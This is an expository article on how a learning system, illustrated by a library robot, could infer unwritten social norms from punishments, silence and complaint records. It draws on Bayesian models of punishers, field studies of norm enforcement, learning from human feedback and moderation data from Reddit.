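In this theory, the authority considers what each possible response would cost or gain it, how much the response would hurt the target, and whether the response is in proportion to the offence. With simpler letters than the original, the total utility of a response is:

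**U(p) = b × T(p) + k × j × J(p) + m × s × S(p)**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | A possible response, such as doing nothing, punishing mildly or punishing harshly |
| T(p) | The consequence for the target: zero for doing nothing, and more negative for harsher punishments |
| J(p) | How well the response restores justice |
| S(p) | The direct consequence for the authority: negative for a cost, positive for a benefit |
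| b | The authority's bias, from −0.5 (wants to hurt the target) to 0.5 (wants to protect the target) |
| j | How much the authority cares about justice, from 0 to 1 |
| s | How selfish the authority is, from 0 to 1 |
| k, m | Constants that set how much justice and self-interest count relative to bias |

The justice term depends on the harshness of the response, h(p), which compares the harm to the target with the wrongness of the act, w:

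**h(p) = c × w − d × T(p) + h₀**

Here c, d and h₀ are constants. T(p) is negative, so more harm to the target means more harshness. The formula makes sense only if c is also negative, because the same punishment seems less harsh for a worse act. J(p) equals h(p) when the response is too lenient (h below zero) and −γ × h(p) when it is too harsh (h above zero), so J(p) is highest when harshness is zero. The constant γ sets how much worse it is to be too harsh than to be too lenient by the same amount.

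The authority usually picks the response with the highest utility, but not always:

**P(p | w, b, j, s) ∝ exp(β × U(p))**

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β means that the authority chooses the best response more reliably. The observer, who is assumed to know T(p) and S(p) for each response, then applies Bayes' rule:

**P(w, b, j, s | p) ∝ P(p | w, b, j, s) × P(w, b, j, s)**

The last factor is what the observer already believed about the act and the authority. The result is a probability for every combination of wrongness, bias, concern for justice and selfishness. To judge how wrong the act probably is, the observer takes each level of wrongness and adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that include it.

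Suppose the librarian can do nothing, give a formal warning or suspend the caller's card, and that T(p) is 0, −0.5 and −1 respectively. Wrongness runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (very wrong), c is −1, h₀ is 0, β is 4 and the other constants are 1. The librarian has nothing to gain or lose herself. If she is unbiased and cares fully about justice, and the call was very wrong, the three responses have utilities of −1, −0.5 and 0. Multiplying these by β and taking exponentials gives 0.018, 0.135 and 1, so she suspends the card with probability 1 / 1.153, or 87%. If the call was harmless, that probability is 1.6%. Now suppose she is as biased against the caller as the model allows and hardly cares about justice (*b* = −0.5, *j* = 0.1). She suspends his card 72% of the time if the call was very wrong and 61% of the time if it was harmless. The just and hostile librarians of the simple example therefore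 differ in their values of *b* and *j*, which can also take values in between.

### Experiments in imaginary villages

Radkani and colleagues invented acts and punishments with no obvious real-life counterpart to control what participants believed at the start. In one of their six scenarios, an authority named Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and may take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated how wrong the act was and how just, biased and selfish the authority was. They gave these ratings before learning the authority's response, and again for each of the three possible responses, in random order. All participants were English-speaking adults in the United States.

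In the first study, 358 people read all six scenarios, each with different background information. One scenario described the authority as caring about justice, and another described it as not particularly caring. Three others described the act as wrong, somewhat wrong or not wrong, and the last gave neither kind of information.

Participants who trusted the authority and knew nothing about the act rated it about 1.3 points more wrong on a seven-point scale if the authority punished it than if it went unpunished. Harsh punishment raised the rating about 0.6 points more than mild punishment did. The difference between punishing and not punishing shrank to about 0.7 points when participants had learned that the authority did not particularly care about justice, and to about 0.3 points when they already believed the act was harmless.

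Participants who already had a firm view of the act drew conclusions about the authority instead. They rated an authority that punished a wrong act about 2.2 points higher on concern for justice than one that let it pass, and an authority that punished a harmless act about 1.5 points lower. Participants also thought that an authority that ignored a wrong act was biased in favour of the target.

Radkani and Saxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, had found much the same in a smaller version with 100 participants and five scenarios. Participants changed their beliefs about an authority's concern for justice most when it failed to punish a very harmful act. Those who had heard that an authority was not motivated by justice were also more likely to answer "I don't know" when asked how wrong the act was. A robot should also be able to answer "I don't know" after a suspension by a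 librarian it distrusts.

To test the model, Radkani and colleagues fitted its constants to five of the six scenarios and predicted the ratings in the sixth, then repeated this, leaving out each scenario in turn. The predicted and actual changes in belief had an average correlation of 0.93 for wrongness, 0.96 for bias, 0.76 for justice and 0.32 for selfishness. The low figure for selfishness is weak evidence against the model, because the authority had nothing to gain or lose in this study and beliefs about its selfishness changed little.

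Two further studies, with 535 and 361 new participants, were harder tests because the researchers kept the constants from the first study but added new situations. One varied whether the authority and the target were allies or competitors, and the other varied whether the authority gained or lost by punishing. For comparison, the researchers used simple formulas to predict each rating separately, based on the harm to the target alone or on both that harm and the consequences for the authority.

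| Change in belief about | Correlation for the full model | Correlation for the better simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Authority's concern for justice | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Authority's bias | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Authority's selfishness | 0.65 | 0.49 |

These results are strong for such a simple model, but they are correlations between averages. Each data point combines many participants' answers about one response in one scenario, so the model may predict an individual's reaction much less accurately. The researchers also gave the model participants' measured starting beliefs, and it predicted how those beliefs would change. A robot in a new library would not have those measurements.

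### Why an ally's punishment teaches more

Suppose the robot knows that the librarian and the caller are close friends. She would rather not hurt him, so if she suspends his card anyway, the call was probably a serious offense. If they are rivals, the suspension is weaker evidence that the call was serious. Radkani and Saxe predicted this effect in 2023 from the bias term in their formula.

The formulas show how large the effect could be when only the librarian's bias changes. The made-up constants stay the same, and she cares fully about justice throughout.

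| Librarian's relationship to the caller | How strongly a suspension favours "very wrong" over "harmless" | How strongly doing nothing favours "harmless" over "very wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Friend (*b* = 0.5) | 280 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| No relationship (*b* = 0) | 55 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| Rival (*b* = −0.5) | 11 to 1 | 280 to 1 |

The most informative responses are the ones that go against the librarian's inclination, including a rival's decision to let the call pass.

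Participants in the second study reasoned in this way, though the effect was modest. They learned more about the act's wrongness when an ally punished it or a competitor ignored it. This pattern was clear when they had no other information about the authority or the act, but it fell just short of statistical significance when they had learned that the authority cared about justice. This makes sense because friendship should matter less to an authority known to be fair. Participants also learned more about an ally's concern for justice than about a competitor's.

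An enforcer's financial interests could matter in a similar way. In the third study, participants thought an authority was less selfish and more just if its choice went against its own interests. But its gains and losses made no difference to how wrong they thought the act was. The study was very unlikely to find such a difference, because participants had already been told whether the act was wrong. Some participants also rejected the stated costs and benefits and gave their own estimates.

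Participants gave an authority some extra credit for justice simply because it had acted against its own interests, and they called an authority more selfish when its response was unjust. The model reproduced only the part of these judgements that depends on how surprising the response was. Radkani and colleagues suggest that people's ideas of selfishness and justice may be more closely connected than the separate terms in the formula allow.

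### When the punisher stands to gain

In real life, people often gain from punishing others. A traffic department keeps the money from its fines, and a reader who shushes someone on the phone gets some quiet. *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) notes that players in experimental games do not typically become more cooperative after being punished, and suggests that their response depends on what they think the punisher's motives are, especially on whether the punisher could benefit.

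*Norm-Signalling Punishment* (Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue, 2022) tested this with 883 people in the United Kingdom, who played a game in groups of three and had a one-in-20 chance of receiving their winnings. One player chose between an equal project, which paid everyone £8, and an unequal one, which paid £12 each to her and one other player but only £6 to the third. Before she chose, another player could attach a fee to the unequal project that would cost each of the two higher-paid players £2. She would still earn £10 from it, more than the equal project paid, so the fee alone gave a purely selfish player no reason to choose the equal project.

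In one version, the player who set the fee was the one she might leave out, so he would gain if the fee made her choose the equal project. In the other, he was the second winner, so the fee could only cost him money and benefit somebody else. Other participants rated, on a five-point scale, how appropriate they thought most people considered each project. The difference between the two projects' ratings measures the injunctive norm in favour of the equal one.

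| | Gap without a fee | Gap with a fee | Chose the equal project without a fee | Chose it with a fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee serves the player who sets it | 1.76 | 0.62 | 47% | 48% |
| Fee serves somebody else | 1.11 | 1.41 | 39% | 55% |

The self-serving fee made the unequal choice seem more acceptable than it did with no fee. It also backfired more often, with 13% of players choosing the equal project only if there was no fee, compared with 4% when the fee served somebody else.

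A learner that merely discounted selfish punishers would not predict this result. In the two-type example, a punishment always raises the belief that an act is wrong, if only slightly, but here it lowered that belief. Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that people may see the unequal choice as legitimate retaliation against someone who uses a fee to get his own way. They note that punishment tends to work in games where it benefits a whole group and to backfire in games where it benefits only the punisher. The day-care fine in Haifa also backfired, but the researchers did not measure the norm itself.

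The two versions of the game differ in cost as well as motive, because the player who set the fee had to pay for it only when it served someone else. *The motive matters* (Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue, 2024), the published version of the study, reports that punishment conveys a somewhat weaker message about the norm when it costs the punisher less. Part of the difference in results could therefore come from the cost. The players also set their fees before anyone had done anything wrong, so the fees were closer to threats than to reprimands.

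Observers are often right to suspect punishers who profit. In an experiment in *Justification and Legitimate Punishment* (Xiao and Tan, 2014), a third party saw whether a player had lied and could then punish the player. When third parties could profit from punishing, most of them punished the player whether or not the player had lied. An observer who saw only their punishments could have learned almost nothing about lying.

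### A society that stays divided

If people use their existing beliefs to interpret punishments, they may still disagree after seeing the same ones. The fourth study tested this with three groups, of 57, 52 and 56 people, who read about an authority that harshly punished four people for daxing on four consecutive days. One group initially believed that daxing was wrong. Another knew nothing about daxing but believed that the authority cared about justice. The last believed that daxing was harmless. The two groups with a view about daxing initially had no information about the authority.

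The researchers then compared the groups in pairs, treating each pair as a society. The people who thought daxing wrong and those who trusted the authority came to agree. By the fourth punishment, their average ratings differed by 0.05 points on how wrong daxing was and by 0.3 points on how much the authority cared about justice. But the people who thought daxing wrong and those who thought it harmless were still 2 points apart on daxing after four punishments, and they now also disagreed about the authority, by about 1.7 points.

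The two-type example produces the same pattern. The table shows how each kind of observer's beliefs change after one authority punishes the same act four times.

| Kind of observer | Belief that the act is wrong | Belief that the authority is just |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the act is wrong, unsure about the authority | 95% → 98% | 50% → 62% |
| Unsure about the act, trusts the authority | 50% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
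| Thinks the act is harmless, unsure about the authority | 5% → 12% | 50% → 8% |

The observers who thought the act harmless become slightly less sure of that, but they mostly change their minds about the authority. Once they have decided that the authority is hostile, they learn very little from its later punishments. All three kinds of observer apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same facts, so the division can last even when everyone is rational.

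Real people start with such differences. In the first study, participants completed a standard questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, which covers deference to authority and a desire to punish rule-breakers. Before seeing any punishment, those who scored higher judged the acts more wrong and the authorities more just. When the researchers simulated four more punishments, the gap between high and low scorers persisted or grew. If a robot asked a few readers whether last week's suspensions had been fair, their answers would partly reflect this attitude.

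In these experiments, punishment never made participants believe that an act was morally right. Radkani and colleagues say the model could predict this only if observers thought an authority might benefit from suppressing good behaviour. The model also covers beliefs, not obedience. *The Limits of Legitimacy* concludes from four experiments on deterrence that observers' moral agreement with the offence predicts deterrence better than the punisher's legitimacy does.

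Parents and librarians could run into the same problem on a smaller scale. MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025) describes a toddler who gets a timeout for biting a sibling. The parent means to teach the toddler not to bite, but if biting seemed reasonable during the squabble, the toddler may conclude only that the parent is unfair. Radkani and Saxe suspect that such mismatches are common, because authorities tend to be confident that their motives are good, while the people they punish are more confident that they did nothing very wrong. A target's protest therefore gives a learner only weak evidence against a rule. The caller who complains that his suspension is outrageous may well believe it even if calls are forbidden.

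### Punishment as a message

If people treat punishments as statements about what is wrong, a punishment's harm may matter less than how clearly it conveys that message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) tested this in four experiments in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*. People expected harmless punishments that communicated disapproval to be as effective as harmful ones, and in some situations they preferred the harmless ones. They readily looked for the message in a punishment, and they expected the target to learn more when the message was easier to infer.

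The results make sense if the target learns from the punisher's intention. If punishment is just an incentive, a harmless one should have no effect, since it gives the target no reason to behave differently. A librarian who silently puts a "no phones" card on a caller's desk does him no harm, but he can tell exactly what she objects to. If she instead charged him £5 without saying why, he might think it was for an overdue book. However, these experiments measured what people expected a punishment to achieve, and people could be wrong about that.

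Observers also use punishment to judge the act itself. In four experiments with 890 participants, *Crime Because Punishment* found that people treated punishment as a sign that an act was harmful, and that punishment could influence their moral judgements.

In Radkani and colleagues' model, a response matters only through its consequences for the target and the authority. A reprimand that harms neither of them therefore has the same utility as doing nothing, and the observer would learn the same from both. If embarrassment counted as a small harm to the target, the observer would take a polite request such as "please take that outside" as evidence of only a trivial offence, when the librarian may simply prefer not to make a scene. Radkani and colleagues list reprimands among the responses that future versions should cover. The robot would need that extension, because most sanctions in a library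 are words and looks.

People also draw conclusions about a punisher from how the punishment is carried out. *Making sense of punishment* (de Vel-Palumbo, 2023), which reports research with 1,189 participants, found that communicating a punishment respectfully affected what punished people thought the punisher was trying to do. According to MIT's account, Saxe advises authorities to make a punishment proportionate and to show concern for the person's future, because observers may otherwise take it as evidence that the authority is a bully.

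Punishers know that others are judging them, and this complicates the inference again. An earlier model by Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, adds the punisher's concern for reputation:

**utility before an audience = direct utility + weight on reputation × probability that the audience forms the desired impression**

To estimate that probability, the punisher imagines an observer doing inverse planning. A punisher who wants to seem unselfish may then become more willing to punish when it is costly and less willing when it is rewarded. The researchers used the model to reproduce results from several published experiments, though they chose its settings by hand instead of fitting them to the data. In one experiment, people could spend up to $0.45 of their $0.50 to punish a stranger who had divided money unfairly. They punished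 more often and more severely when watched by someone who would later decide whether to trust them. In another, a small reward for punishing made people less willing to do it, and only a very large one restored their willingness.

A librarian might suspend the card of someone who makes a phone call because her manager is standing behind her, and a learner that ignored the manager would overestimate how serious the offence was. *A computational model of strategic punishment in divided societies* extends this approach to authorities with a polarised audience, for whom the punishment that best teaches a norm may not best protect their legitimacy.

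### What the learner gains and what it must know

Modelling the punisher lets the robot use what it learns from one rule when learning another. If it learns from an incident about coffee cups that a librarian is fair, it can learn more from her next reprimand, about phones. It can also learn from the severity of a punishment, which a simple record of sanctions would omit. And it can lower its opinion of the punisher after an undeserved punishment, instead of adopting a rule that nobody else recognises.

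But it needs a lot of background knowledge. It has to know which responses were open to the librarian, because if she has no power to suspend a card, her not suspending one means nothing. It has to estimate how much each response would hurt this particular reader, because losing his card may not matter to him if he is leaving town tomorrow. It should also know whether the two are friends or rivals, and who else is watching.

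The formulas also assume that the authority knows how wrong the act is. A new librarian who has misread the staff handbook will punish the wrong things even if she is neither biased nor selfish. An observer who uses this model would take her mistakes as either evidence of a real rule or signs of bad character. Radkani and colleagues' model has no separate term for honest error, although one could add the authority's own beliefs.

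A robot that knows nothing about the act or the librarian can't work out from one punishment both whether the act is wrong and whether she is just. It can make progress by watching how she treats acts whose status it already knows. In the two-type example, suppose the robot starts out 30% sure that the librarian is just. A just librarian leaves a harmless act, such as quietly turning pages, alone 90% of the time and a hostile one only 30% of the time, so each harmless act she ignores triples the odds that she is just. After three of them, the robot is 92% sure that she is. If she then punishes a phone call, its belief that calls are wrong rises from 50% to 84%, instead of the 58% it would have reached without those observations. The robot learns more from seeing her ignore three harmless acts than it would have from three extra suspensions.

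It is unclear how well the inferences in the imaginary villages describe people in ordinary life. Participants rated all three possible responses side by side, which may have made them pay more attention to severity than someone who sees a single punishment. The authorities were also strangers with formal power, and the model does not yet distinguish them from peers or from victims who punish on their own behalf. Some supporting evidence comes from *Perceived legitimacy of authority influences rule endorsement and intent to comply* (Radkani, Qian and Saxe, 2025), in which people were asked about 50 realistic rules, ranging from very good to very bad. People were more likely to endorse a rule and to say they would follow it if they saw the authority that set it as legitimate, meaning impartial, competent and benevolent. Radkani and colleagues left open whether children make similar inferences,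 but according to a symposium summary from the Society for Research in Child Development, children learn new norms by watching legitimate authorities punish.

A designer could ask a language model for the missing background knowledge, such as how a typical librarian or reader would respond to a phone call, but some models overestimate how often people object. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared such predictions with people's own and found that language models predicted too much gossip and verbal confrontation. People hold back more often than the models predicted, because they consider whether they are close enough to the offender, how serious the offence is and whether somebody else has a better claim to object. Some of the models did predict that strangers would do nothing. A robot that relied on the other models would expect a complaint after almost every violation, so if nobody complained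 about a call, it would conclude too readily that the call was allowed.

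## What silence means when most violations go unpunished

To interpret silence correctly, a robot needs to know how often people object when somebody breaks a norm they care about. Researchers have measured this by breaking norms on purpose in front of strangers, and by asking people to report each day on the wrongdoing they noticed.

### How often strangers object

*Norm enforcement in the city* (Balafoutas and Nikiforakis, 2012) describes an experiment in the main subway station in Athens. The research team broke each of two norms 150 times in front of passengers who did not know about the experiment. In one version, a team member stood on the left side of an escalator, which passengers keep clear for people walking up, and blocked whoever was behind for about eight seconds. In the other, a team member threw a ball of paper or an empty bottle on the floor a few metres ahead of a passenger.

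Passengers enforced the escalator norm in 29 cases and the littering norm in only 6. The violator on the escalator ignored the first request, so passengers counted as enforcing that norm only if they insisted. Another eight asked once and gave up. In laboratory games in Athens, by contrast, 89% of participants had paid to punish another player.

The passengers' silence did not mean they approved. When the researchers surveyed other people at the station, 68 out of 75 said littering would bother them "quite a lot" or "a lot", compared with 34 out of 75 for blocking the escalator. Yet people enforced the norm against littering far less often than the norm against blocking the escalator. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis suggest this is because everyone knows not to litter. Someone who does it anyway probably doesn't care what others think and may turn nasty if challenged, whereas someone who blocks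 an escalator may just be new to the subway.

Other researchers have since staged littering elsewhere. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach staged it on platforms at two train stations in Cologne (*Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, 2016). Winter and Zhang did so at metro entrances in Bonn and Cologne (*Social norm enforcement in ethnically diverse communities*, 2018). Berger and Hevenstone compared Swiss cities with New York (*Norm enforcement in the city revisited*, 2016), and Fradera reports their figures (*Researchers chucked litter on the streets of New York and Bern*, 2016).

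| Experiment | Violation | Direct objections |
|---|---|---|
| Athens (Balafoutas and Nikiforakis) | Blocking an escalator | 29 of 150 (19%) |
| Athens (Balafoutas and Nikiforakis) | Littering | 6 of 150 (4%) |
| Cologne (Balafoutas and colleagues) | Littering | 59 of 404 (15%) |
| Bonn and Cologne (Winter and Zhang) | Littering | 10% of 3,249 |
| Switzerland (Berger and Hevenstone) | Littering | 10% |
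| New York (Berger and Hevenstone) | Littering | 4% |

These averages can also mislead a learner by hiding differences between groups of violators and enforcers, and they leave out quieter reactions. In Switzerland, people shook their heads or muttered a remark in a quarter of littering incidents, and somebody tidied up in 13%. Direct challenges were less common in messy surroundings. They followed fewer than 3% of incidents where the researchers had put rubbish bags around the bin, compared with nearly 8% where they had cleaned up. Similarly, if several readers are already on the phone, the next caller may meet less resistance.

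In half of the Cologne trials, the actor dropped some books shortly after littering. Passengers then reprimanded her only 9% of the time, compared with 20% when she dropped no books. But only 12% of passengers helped her pick the books up, whereas 43% had helped in an earlier experiment where nobody littered. Many passengers were apparently punishing her by withholding help. Nikiforakis explains in NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment* that this is safer, because a reprimand can provoke retaliation. Withholding help is also hard for a learner to recognise as punishment, because 57% of passengers didn't help even when nobody had littered. Ignoring the books is therefore only weak evidence of disapproval, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 (0.88 / 0.57).

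The actor threw down either a coffee cup or a large bag of rubbish. People surveyed at the station thought the bag was worse, but passengers objected to it no more often and no more harshly. Among those surveyed who said they would be bothered but would not object, 54% gave fear of retaliation as a reason in the cup case and 67% in the bag case. Malle and colleagues' suggestion that a learner can judge a norm's strength from the intensity of people's reactions may therefore not hold among strangers.

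### What people do about those they know

In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) studied reactions to violations by family, friends and colleagues as well as strangers. For two weeks, 257 Dutch adults answered a daily survey about behaviour they had thought wrong that day. One to two weeks after each event, the researchers asked what else they had done about it. Participants could report more than one response.

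| Response | Same day, all events | Same day, if present at the event | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told somebody else | 44% | 46% | 45% |
| Confronted the offender | 35% | 43% | 25% |
| Avoided the offender | 35% | 37% | 28% |

Participants reported only behaviour that they had noticed and minded, and chose the most important case if there were several, so the 35% for confrontation is not an enforcement rate. Molho and colleagues also acknowledge that taking part may have made people more attentive and more willing to intervene. The staged experiments included observers who didn't care, so they are a better guide to how a room full of strangers would react.

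Participants were more likely to confront someone if they were the victim, if they had more power than the offender, or if they valued the offender highly. When the behaviour seemed more seriously wrong, they gossiped more and avoided the offender more, but confronted him less. A library robot should therefore expect objections to a phone call to come mostly from the reader at the next desk, staff and the caller's friends. People may respond to the most serious offences by gossiping where the robot can't hear them.

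### What rare enforcement does to the odds

In Cranefield and colleagues' model, the enforcement rate determines how much a sanction or silence should change the learner's beliefs. Suppose people sanction 5% of violations, and the rate of non-normative punishment is still 1%. If the library forbids phone calls, a call draws a sanction with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.01. One sanction therefore multiplies the odds of a ban by about 6, instead of 98 as under the original settings. A call that nobody objects to multiplies the odds by 0.95, so it takes about 35 such calls to cancel one sanction.

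Now suppose the robot sees 20 calls, of which one draws a sanction. This is about what it should expect if there is a ban and people enforce it 5% of the time. The two calculations below use the same evidence:

- **With 5% enforcement:** 5.95 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 2.2, so the odds of a ban roughly double.
- **With 98% enforcement:** 98 × 0.0199¹⁹ ≈ 5 × 10⁻³¹, so the odds fall by a factor of about 10³⁰.

More observation would make the second learner's error worse. The ban is real, but each further batch of 20 calls would cut the odds the learner assigns to it by another factor of 10³⁰.

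If the rate of non-normative punishment were also 5%, one sanction would only double the odds that an act is forbidden, even for a learner using the correct enforcement rate.

The Athens figures show that the strength of this evidence can be a poor guide to the strength of a norm. Suppose that without a norm, passengers would still have objected 1% of the time. A learner that knew the true rates of objection and watched all 150 littering incidents would raise its odds of a norm against littering about 50-fold. The 150 escalator incidents would raise its odds of the escalator norm by a factor of about 10²⁶, even though fewer people said they would mind that violation than said they would mind littering.

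### Why people stay silent

Silence after a phone call can have several causes, and only permission is a reason to doubt the rule.

| Cause of silence | In the library | What the robot could check |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Nobody minds calls | Whether staff take calls there themselves |
| No witness | The only other reader is wearing headphones | Who could have seen or heard the call |
| Fear | The caller looks ready for an argument | Whether readers object once a guard is nearby |
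| Cost | A reader has an exam in an hour and can't spare the time | Whether less busy readers object |
| Politeness | A reader thinks that only staff should tell people off | Whether readers glance at the front desk |
| A later sanction | A reader complains on her way out | The complaints book |

In Athens, fear was the most common reason for not objecting. Of the people who would be bothered but would not object, 61% mentioned it. Politeness matters because communities also have norms about who may object and how. *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* asked people how appropriate it was to confront, avoid or gossip about someone who sings in a library, or to do nothing. In a survey about social distancing during the pandemic, *Risk, sanctions and norm change* found that people were about 7 percentage points more willing to sanction someone for standing too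 close in a queue if they knew that most others approved of doing so.

A robot can account for these causes by breaking the enforcement rate into parts. Suppose calls are banned, and a bystander notices 80% of them, minds 90% of those they notice and objects to 10% of those they mind. If the robot detects 70% of objections, it should use a rate of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.7, or about 5%.

The robot can then adjust the parts to fit the situation. If the only bystander is wearing headphones, the rate is close to zero and the robot learns almost nothing from silence. If the bystander is a librarian who speaks up 80% of the time, the rate is about 40%. Her silence multiplies the odds of a ban by 0.6, about the same effect as ten silent calls among strangers.

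The length of the silence also matters. In *The Sanctioning Dilemma*, Przepiorka and Berger had someone play music on a phone in an open-plan train car and measured how long it took for anyone to object. A ten-second phone call may end before the other readers have decided whether to say something.

### Why a well-kept norm produces hardly any sanctions

Suppose the phones of 1,000 readers ring at their desks, where calls are banned, and people punish 5% of violations. If half of the readers ignore the ban, there are 500 violations and about 25 punishments. If only 1% ignore it, there are ten violations, and quite possibly none is punished. If people also punish 1% of the 990 obedient readers for something no rule forbids (non-normative punishment), about ten of them are punished. A robot that relied on punishment would then see more evidence for rules that don't exist than for the ban on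 calls.

This is also why researchers break norms themselves. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis note that violations of a well-established norm are usually too rare to study otherwise. The Athens subway stations in their study, for example, were noticeably free of litter.

Widespread obedience may even reduce the sanction each violator can expect. *On social norms and beliefs* (Garcia and Wei, 2021) presents a Bayesian model in which people can't observe each other's behaviour perfectly, and the expected sanction is lowest when obedience is most common. In the library, a reader who hears a murmur behind the shelves might suspect a phone call if many people make them. If hardly anyone does, she would be more likely to assume the murmur is innocent and ignore it.

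### Learning what one person's silence means

A member of staff, unlike a bystander, may be trying to teach the robot, so her silence can be much more informative. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) presents a way to estimate what a particular teacher means by silence.

In their model, the teacher first decides whether the learner's action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ₊ if she thinks the action was right, and otherwise rewards it. She stays silent with probability μ₋ if she thinks it was wrong, and otherwise punishes it. This gives:

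**P(silence if the action was right) = (1 − ε) × μ₊ + ε × μ₋**

**P(silence if the action was wrong) = ε × μ₊ + (1 − ε) × μ₋**

The table uses values from the researchers' simulations, with ε = 0.05.

| Teacher's strategy | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence if right | Silence if wrong | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | Nothing |
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% | Wrong, by about 6 to 1 |
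| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% | Right, by about 6 to 1 |

A learner seldom knows the strategy in advance. The I-SABL algorithm infers it from cases where earlier feedback has shown which action is right. Suppose the robot considers the three strategies equally likely and knows that it may wait by the door. If the librarian twice says nothing when it waits there, the probability that she mostly punishes rises from 33% to 96%. If she then says nothing when it phones from the corridor, her silence is about five times as likely if calls are allowed there as if they are forbidden.

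Loftin and colleagues tested the algorithm by asking volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield, using one key for reward and another for punishment. I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence. Only 26 people completed a session, and most participants had experience training dogs.

In simulations of a longer task, misreading the teacher's silence hurt learning more than ignoring it. When the teacher mostly punished, I-SABL needed about 76 steps to identify the right behaviour, and a learner that ignored silence needed about 191. A learner that assumed the teacher mostly rewarded usually failed to identify it at all, because it took her silent approval for criticism.

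People's strategies for rewarding and punishing vary too much for a designer to choose one in advance. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) report in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* that volunteers mostly rewarded in 125 of 227 sessions, both rewarded and punished in 93, mostly punished in 6 and rarely did either in 3. But paid online workers who trained the same dog both rewarded and punished in 151 of 178 sessions.

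A teacher may also change her strategy. In about 7% of sessions in the first study, volunteers began by mostly rewarding and ended by both rewarding and punishing, perhaps because they started to punish the few remaining mistakes. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that people's feedback on an action depends on how the learner currently behaves. If a librarian stops praising the robot for keeping quiet, she may have come to expect quiet.

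Ordinary readers would be in the group that responds least often. If they never praise anyone, object to 5% of violations and make no mistakes, the formulas give silence a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.95 in favour of permission. That is close to 1, so I-SABL can't learn much from them.

### What the robot can do instead

The robot could treat the enforcement rate as unknown. Suppose it considers rates of 5%, 50% and 98% equally likely. After one sanction in 20 calls, its odds of a ban fall by a quarter, whereas they would fall by a factor of 10³⁰ if it assumed a rate of 98%. After two sanctions in 40 calls, the odds are about 1.7 times their starting value. The robot learns more slowly than if it had known the rate, but it recovers from a bad guess.

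This fails if the robot sets no lower limit on the enforcement rate, because a rule that nobody enforces predicts the same reactions as no rule. The robot could instead borrow a rate from a norm it already knows, but that rate could be badly wrong, since people in the Athens station enforced one norm nearly five times as often as the other.

Evidence from compliance doesn't depend on how often violations are punished. With the settings from Cranefield and colleagues' model, about six readers who leave their desks to take calls provide as much evidence as one sanction when 5% of violations are punished. Watching these readers disturbs nobody, but the robot has to know where they would have taken the calls without a rule.

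Asking is usually the best remedy, because people readily admit to disapproval that they don't act on. Before their experiment, Winter and Zhang found that 85% of people surveyed in the same neighbourhoods would be very bothered by littering. If 10% would say the same about an act that no norm forbids, each such answer has a likelihood ratio of 8.5, which is more than the robot would get from a sanction. The robot should ask whether calls bother people rather than whether they would object, because 56% said they would reprimand a litterer and only 10% of passers-by did. However, the robot has to interrupt someone and must already suspect a particular rule. People may also give a polite answer to a robot that obviously wants to make a call.

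The last option is a trial of the kind Savarimuthu and colleagues suggest, limited to a short, quiet call. Among strangers who enforce a ban 5% of the time, the robot would have to make about 17 calls on average before anyone objected. With a librarian who enforces it 40% of the time, it would need two or three. People may also react differently to a robot than to a human caller, for instance because they fear retaliation less or find it funny. If the robot does try this, it should choose a moment when a librarian is listening and tell her what it wants to find out, though it could then simply ask her instead of making the call.

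## Biased enforcement and unrepresentative complaints

The library robot could learn much faster by reading the front desk's book of past complaints than by waiting for new ones. Engineers can also train a learner on the far larger complaint records that online forums and city governments keep. The learner can allow for rare complaints by assuming a low enforcement rate. But people also object to some offenders, places and offences much more than to others, and a learner that ignores this can learn the wrong rule.

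### Norms in a record of removals

Reddit is a discussion site divided into more than a million communities, called subreddits. Volunteer moderators remove comments that they think are out of place, and about half of all subreddits have no written rules. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, recovered unwritten norms from 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 subreddits over ten months. They worked as follows:

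1. They saved public comments as they appeared, checked a day later which ones moderators had removed, and looked up the missing text in their own copy.
2. They discarded about a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often delete everything below an offending comment, including harmless replies.
3. For each subreddit, they trained a program to tell its removed comments from an equal number that moderators had left up.
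4. They ran all 100 programs on every removed comment, to predict which other subreddits would have removed it too.
5. They grouped the subreddits whose programs agreed, and used software to sort the comments that each group would remove into topics. Three people then read ten comments from each topic and tried to name the norm that the comments had broken.

This produced eight norms that hold across almost all the subreddits, 21 shared by groups of subreddits and 15 specific to individual ones. The general norms include bans on personal attacks and racist or homophobic hate speech. Some of the narrower norms would surprise a newcomer. Moderators in several subreddits remove comments that only say thank you, perhaps because such comments clutter the discussion. Moderators of AskReddit, a question-and-answer forum, remove comments that cite Wikipedia, although no written rule forbids it.

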